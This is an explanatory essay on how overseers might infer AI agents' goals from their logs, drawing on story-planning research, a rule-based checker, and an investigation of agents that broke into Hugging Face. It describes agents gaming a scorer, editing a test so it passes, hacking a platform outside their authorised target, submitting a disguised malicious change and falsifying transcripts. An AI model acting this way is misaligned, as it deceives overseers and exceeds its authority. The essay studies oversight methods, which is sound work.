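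A large gap also does not show why a model wants the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and both would lead the model to write the same code and break the same promises in these tests. If the model believed that the grader's scores could no longer affect it, it should still try to please the grader if it valued approval for its own sake, but would have no reason to if it was protecting another goal. The researchers did not test this situation.

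## A story planner's test applied to an AI agent's log

An overseer who can't retrain copies of an agent may have only its log to go on. Story planners offer a way to examine that log one action at a time. In Sabre, an action is explained if a character's own beliefs and goals give a reason for it. Sabre starts with the goals and beliefs and searches for actions, so an overseer would have to use the test in reverse, inferring the goals and beliefs from the actions in the log.

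### Working backwards from a player's actions

In *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*, Farrell and Ware (2020) tried this on people playing a game. They adapted a method that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2009. For each goal an agent might have, a planner finds the most efficient plan that includes everything the agent has done. The goal whose plan is most efficient is considered the most likely. This works for agents that plan efficiently and know all the facts, but people playing games often don't.

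The adapted method starts with a list of candidates, each of which combines a set of intentions with a set of beliefs, some possibly false. It has four steps:

1. The program changes the planning problem so that every solution must contain the observed actions in the right order.
2. It makes a copy of the problem for each candidate and adds that candidate's intentions and beliefs to the initial state.
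3. For each copy, it generates sequences of events that solve the problem, and records which actions the intentions and beliefs explain.
4. It keeps the candidates that explain the most observed actions. Among these, it keeps the ones that need the fewest unexplained actions.

Several candidate goals may remain even if the program has seen everything that happened. A character may abandon a plan halfway, before taking the only steps that would have shown its goal.

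In their first test, Farrell and Ware used computer-generated stories about three characters who find, trade and lie about three objects. They gave the program all or part of a story and ten candidates, one of which had produced it. In 855 trials, the program narrowed the list to the correct candidate 242 times (28 per cent) and failed to eliminate any candidate 22 times. When it had the whole story, it left about two candidates on average. Although the stories had at most five actions, the 10,000 comparisons took about three weeks of processor time. Every list included the correct candidate, which an overseer can't count on.

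The second test used a police training simulation. The player controls an officer who faces a man with a knife, and the best ending is for the man to surrender. Players have to discover that the officer is safe behind the police car, that approaching the man makes him want to attack, and that pointing a gun at him does too. A player may be wrong about any of these three facts, which gives eight sets of beliefs. Combining these with six sets of intentions gave 48 candidates. Three trained raters watched videos of 33 games and judged what each player had wanted and believed.

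| Games compared | Number | Program matched the raters | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those where most raters agreed on every intention and belief | 12 | 8 (67%) | 17% |
| All | 33 | 20 (61%) | 1% |

For the 12 games, a match means that the raters' answer was among the program's surviving candidates, which numbered eight on average. For all 33, it means that most of the candidates the raters considered plausible had survived. Farrell and Ware did not know what the players had wanted, so the test measures agreement with other observers, who agreed only moderately with one another.

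In one game, the officer walked up to the man, drew a gun, moved away, came back, and shot him. In all four surviving candidates, the player wanted the man to surrender but did not know that distance and cover would help. The raters reached the same conclusion. An observer who ignored beliefs might well have decided that the player wanted to kill the man.

The program did worse when players repeatedly ordered the man to surrender. They may have repeated the order because the simulation gave no clear sign that it had worked. But in the program's model of the game, players had seen the effect of the first order, so the program could find no purpose for a second. Candidates with the goal of killing the man often explained more of the actions, even though the raters agreed that these players wanted him to surrender.

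Farrell and Ware blame such errors on the simulation and the design of the experiment, and think the method is sound. They may be right, but an overseer would need a similar model of the agent's surroundings. If her model assumed that an agent always sees the result of a command, an agent that lost the output and reran the command could appear to have a worse goal than it really had.

### A coding agent that changes a test

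An invented example shows how the test might work on an AI agent. A shop asks an agent to repair a program that calculates delivery charges and fails two of its tests. The log contains four actions:

1. The agent reads the program's code.
2. It edits a line that adds the charge twice.
3. It runs the tests. One of the two now passes. The other expects a charge of £4 on an order of exactly £50, but the program charges nothing.
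4. It changes the test's expected value from £4 to £0.

The overseer considers two goals, "make the program correct" and "make the tests pass". Under both goals, the agent must hand in its work, which it can do only after a run in which every test passes. It must also read code before editing it. The overseer needs these rules because Sabre's characters never act to find something out. With the rules, reading the code and running the tests become ordinary steps in a plan.

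| Action | What the agent must believe if it wants a correct program | What it must believe if it wants the tests to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | A fault in the code is causing the failures | A fault in the code is causing the failures |
| Edit the line | The edit will correct the charges | The edit will produce the charges the tests expect |
| Run the tests | The program is correct and will pass | The program will pass |
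| Change the expected value | The program is right and the test is wrong | The program will pass with the new value |

The first three actions fit both goals. The agent was wrong to expect every test to pass, but its plan only had to be possible given what it believed at the time.

If the agent believed the £4 test was right, it must have believed the program charged too little. Changing the test would then allow it to hand in a faulty program. The last action therefore fits the first goal only if the agent believed the test was wrong. It fits the second goal whatever the agent believed about the correct charge.

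The overseer can look for a source of that belief. Suppose the code the agent read contains a comment saying that delivery is free on orders of £50 or more. The agent would then have had good reason to think the test was wrong, and both goals would explain all four actions. To distinguish between the goals, the overseer could run the agent again with a comment that supports the test. Researchers studying o3 similarly changed what it believed about its grader.

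Now suppose the log has no such comment, and nothing else in it indicates the correct charge. If the overseer accepts only beliefs that the log supports, the first goal explains three actions and the second explains four, so Farrell and Ware's method would keep only the second.

### When every action has an explanation

A real agent could have many goals besides these two, but adding more candidates makes the test weaker, because any action that changes something serves the goal of making that change. For example, an agent that wanted the expected value to be £0 had a one-step plan to achieve it. If the overseer allows a goal like this for every action, she will never find an unexplained action.

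Allowing the agent to hold any belief causes the same problem. If the agent deleted the shop's backups, it might have wanted a correct program and believed that the backups were causing the fault.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. If there are g possible sets of goals, and the agent may be right or wrong about each of k facts, then

number of candidates = g × 2ᵏ

The police simulation had six sets of goals and three facts, which gave 6 × 2³ = 48 candidate explanations. Ten sets of goals and 20 facts would give about 10.5 million. If one in six remained, as in the simulation, the overseer would have to choose among more than 1.7 million explanations.

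Farrell and Ware leave the choice among surviving candidates to the user, because it depends on the purpose. A tutoring program might assume that a student has as many mistaken beliefs as possible, to avoid skipping a lesson. In the police simulation, it might be best to assume that the officer meant well if any plausible candidate allows it.

An overseer could build that last rule into the test by allowing only goals that the agent's instructions authorise and beliefs that the log supports. She would then check whether an agent with authorised goals, knowing what this one had seen, could have had a reason for each action, instead of trying to identify the agent's goal. A person would review any action that failed this check.

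The test works even if the overseer hasn't thought of the agent's real goal. If the maid's only authorised goal were to dust the study, unlocking the desk would fail the test, whether she meant to steal a letter or plant a forged one.

The restriction on beliefs matters as much as the restriction on goals. *Don't Give Me That Story!* (Farrell, 2022) gives the example of Ann, who goes to a coffee shop because she wants coffee. While she is out, Bob leaves a coffee on her desk. Ann walks out of the shop without buying anything, returns to her desk and drinks the coffee Bob left. A planner that ignores beliefs accepts this story because Ann's plan gets her coffee. Farrell objects that Ann couldn't have known about the coffee, but notes that readers can easily explain her return by supposing that Bob phoned her. An overseer should treat Ann's departure from the shop as unexplained unless there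 is a record of the call.

This rule would raise false alarms if applied too strictly, because language models know many things from training that no log records. For example, an agent wouldn't have to look anything up to know that a test is wrong if it expects February 2023 to have 29 days. The overseer could allow beliefs like this when she can easily check them herself. She should not accept that a test is wrong just because the agent says so, since an agent that only wanted the tests to pass could say the same thing.

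She also has to decide what the instructions authorise. "Repair the program" might or might not include permission to correct a faulty test.

Even the restricted test would clear an agent if the authorised goal also explained every action its hidden goal required. For example, it would clear the agent that chose one of two repairs to get administrator access. The overseer could also require that a plan not use a permission if the agent knew of another plan that didn't need it. That would catch this agent, but not one whose task happened to require the access anyway.

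### Can language models do the checking?

A person could apply the test to four actions, but a long log would require a program. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?*, the benchmark in which language models write story plans for a logic solver to check, gives some indication of how well models handle characters' intentions. Each model made 30 attempts at two stories. The secret-agent story required only a possible sequence of actions, while the Aladdin story also required a motive for every intentional action.

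| Model | Valid secret-agent plans | Valid Aladdin plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 28 | 0 |
| o1 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 15 |

In longer versions of the Aladdin story, most of o1's failed plans were possible sequences of events in which a character acted without a valid motive. In one, Aladdin kills the dragon because it seems threatening, then takes the lamp and casts a spell for no reason. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* reports that failed plans often depended on motives the story had not established, although the prompt explicitly warned against this. Human readers also supply missing motives. A checker that did the same would overlook the unexplained actions an overseer wants to find.

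The benchmark is weak evidence about how well models can check plans, though. The models had to write the plans, which is probably harder than finding a fault in an existing one, and current models are much more capable than the ones tested. A better test would plant unexplained actions in real logs and count how many a model found.

A checker also needs to know what each action in a log did. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard vocabulary of 10 kinds of action, such as planning, executing and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower kinds and then into 120 still narrower ones. In a test on sentences from research papers, a language model and the main human coder agreed well about the 10 kinds (0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Such labels could help an overseer navigate a long log. But they describe the type of activity, not what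 it changed, so repairing a program and weakening its tests could get the same label.

### Turning requirements into rules

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model breaks the requirements into simple questions of fact, answers them from the log and writes rules that connect the answers. A logic solver then determines whether the log satisfies the rules. In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the trip involves a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, which satisfies the budget rule, but it books the hotel from 15 March and the flight lands on 16 March, which breaks the date rule.

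An overseer could write a similar rule for the delivery program:

the agent changed the expected value ⇒ (it had seen a source for the correct charge) ∧ (the source agrees with the new value)

Here ⇒ means "only if" and ∧ means "and". Of the two logs, only the one with the comment about free delivery satisfies this rule. The solver can reach this result without representing the agent's goal.

Zhou and colleagues tested their system on unsafe actions, broken requirements and fabricated results, but not on checking for goals. They report an average improvement of 16.6 per cent over language models that judged the logs directly. The gain was largest for fabricated results, where the system was 90 to 97 per cent accurate, compared with 61 to 71 per cent for direct judgement. Its accuracy on these stayed above 90 per cent even when the checking model was about a tenth of the agent's size.

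These figures measure agreement with other AI systems, because the reference answers came from a vote among three language models. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the checker in the main comparison. If the voters missed a fabricated result and the checker found it, the checker was marked wrong.

The solver uses only facts about actions and their results, not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't change how it combines those facts. But a language model still writes the rules and extracts the facts, and Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to these two steps. With the delivery program, the model might omit the rule about expected values or misread the comment. The solver would then reason correctly from incomplete rules or wrong facts. The researchers also acknowledge that someone who understood such rules could design an agent that satisfied them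 while pursuing a hidden objective.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could trick it.

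Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The task designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. The agents found another way to work out the data, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using it. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the data and passed. Their long effort to deceive the scorer therefore makes sense only given their false belief that it would read the transcripts.

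Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To study motives, they used other AI agents to read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and tag every reason for joining.

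| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When each agent in the analysis was assigned one main reason, the scorer accounted for about 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Greenblatt's own short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also lists the scorer as the most common reason.

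METR cautions that agents' two main reasons for taking private data were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts for something besides a solution. The actions alone would not have shown which goal an agent had. But many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and an agent that believes there is no solution has little reason to look for one. The investigators inferred the agents' goals from their beliefs, as in the explained-action test.

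Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something useful, so Sabre would have trouble explaining why they joined.

The percentages are rough because the investigators did not have time to inspect the tags in detail, and the AI agents that did the tagging were often unreliable. The taggers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule this out.

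The analysis agents also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one attacker submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face with a misleadingly innocent description. An analysis agent suggested that this might be less worrying than it looked, because other agents had approved the change and, for all the attacker knew, the owner might have approved it too. An overseer who accepted only beliefs that the log supported would have rejected the excuse about the owner.

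The logs were not fully reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command or got a different result. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but more careful tampering would have been harder to detect. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This makes it better evidence of their motives than reasoning written to impress a grader. This difference is also a reason not to rely on a checker that uses only the recorded actions and results.

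An overseer would not have needed to know the motive to stop the attack. The instructions authorised each agent to exploit one program, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The break-in would have failed the restricted test whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer.

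The motive matters more for preventing another incident. Hiding the solutions more securely would do little to stop agents that were trying to trick a grader. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigation did not cover training.

The investigators also couldn't test their conclusion by experiment, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the incident. With access, they could have put new agents in a sealed copy of the test and given them a full description of the scorer. The agents would then have had no reason to break in just to learn how the scorer worked, but they would still have had a reason if they were looking for solutions.
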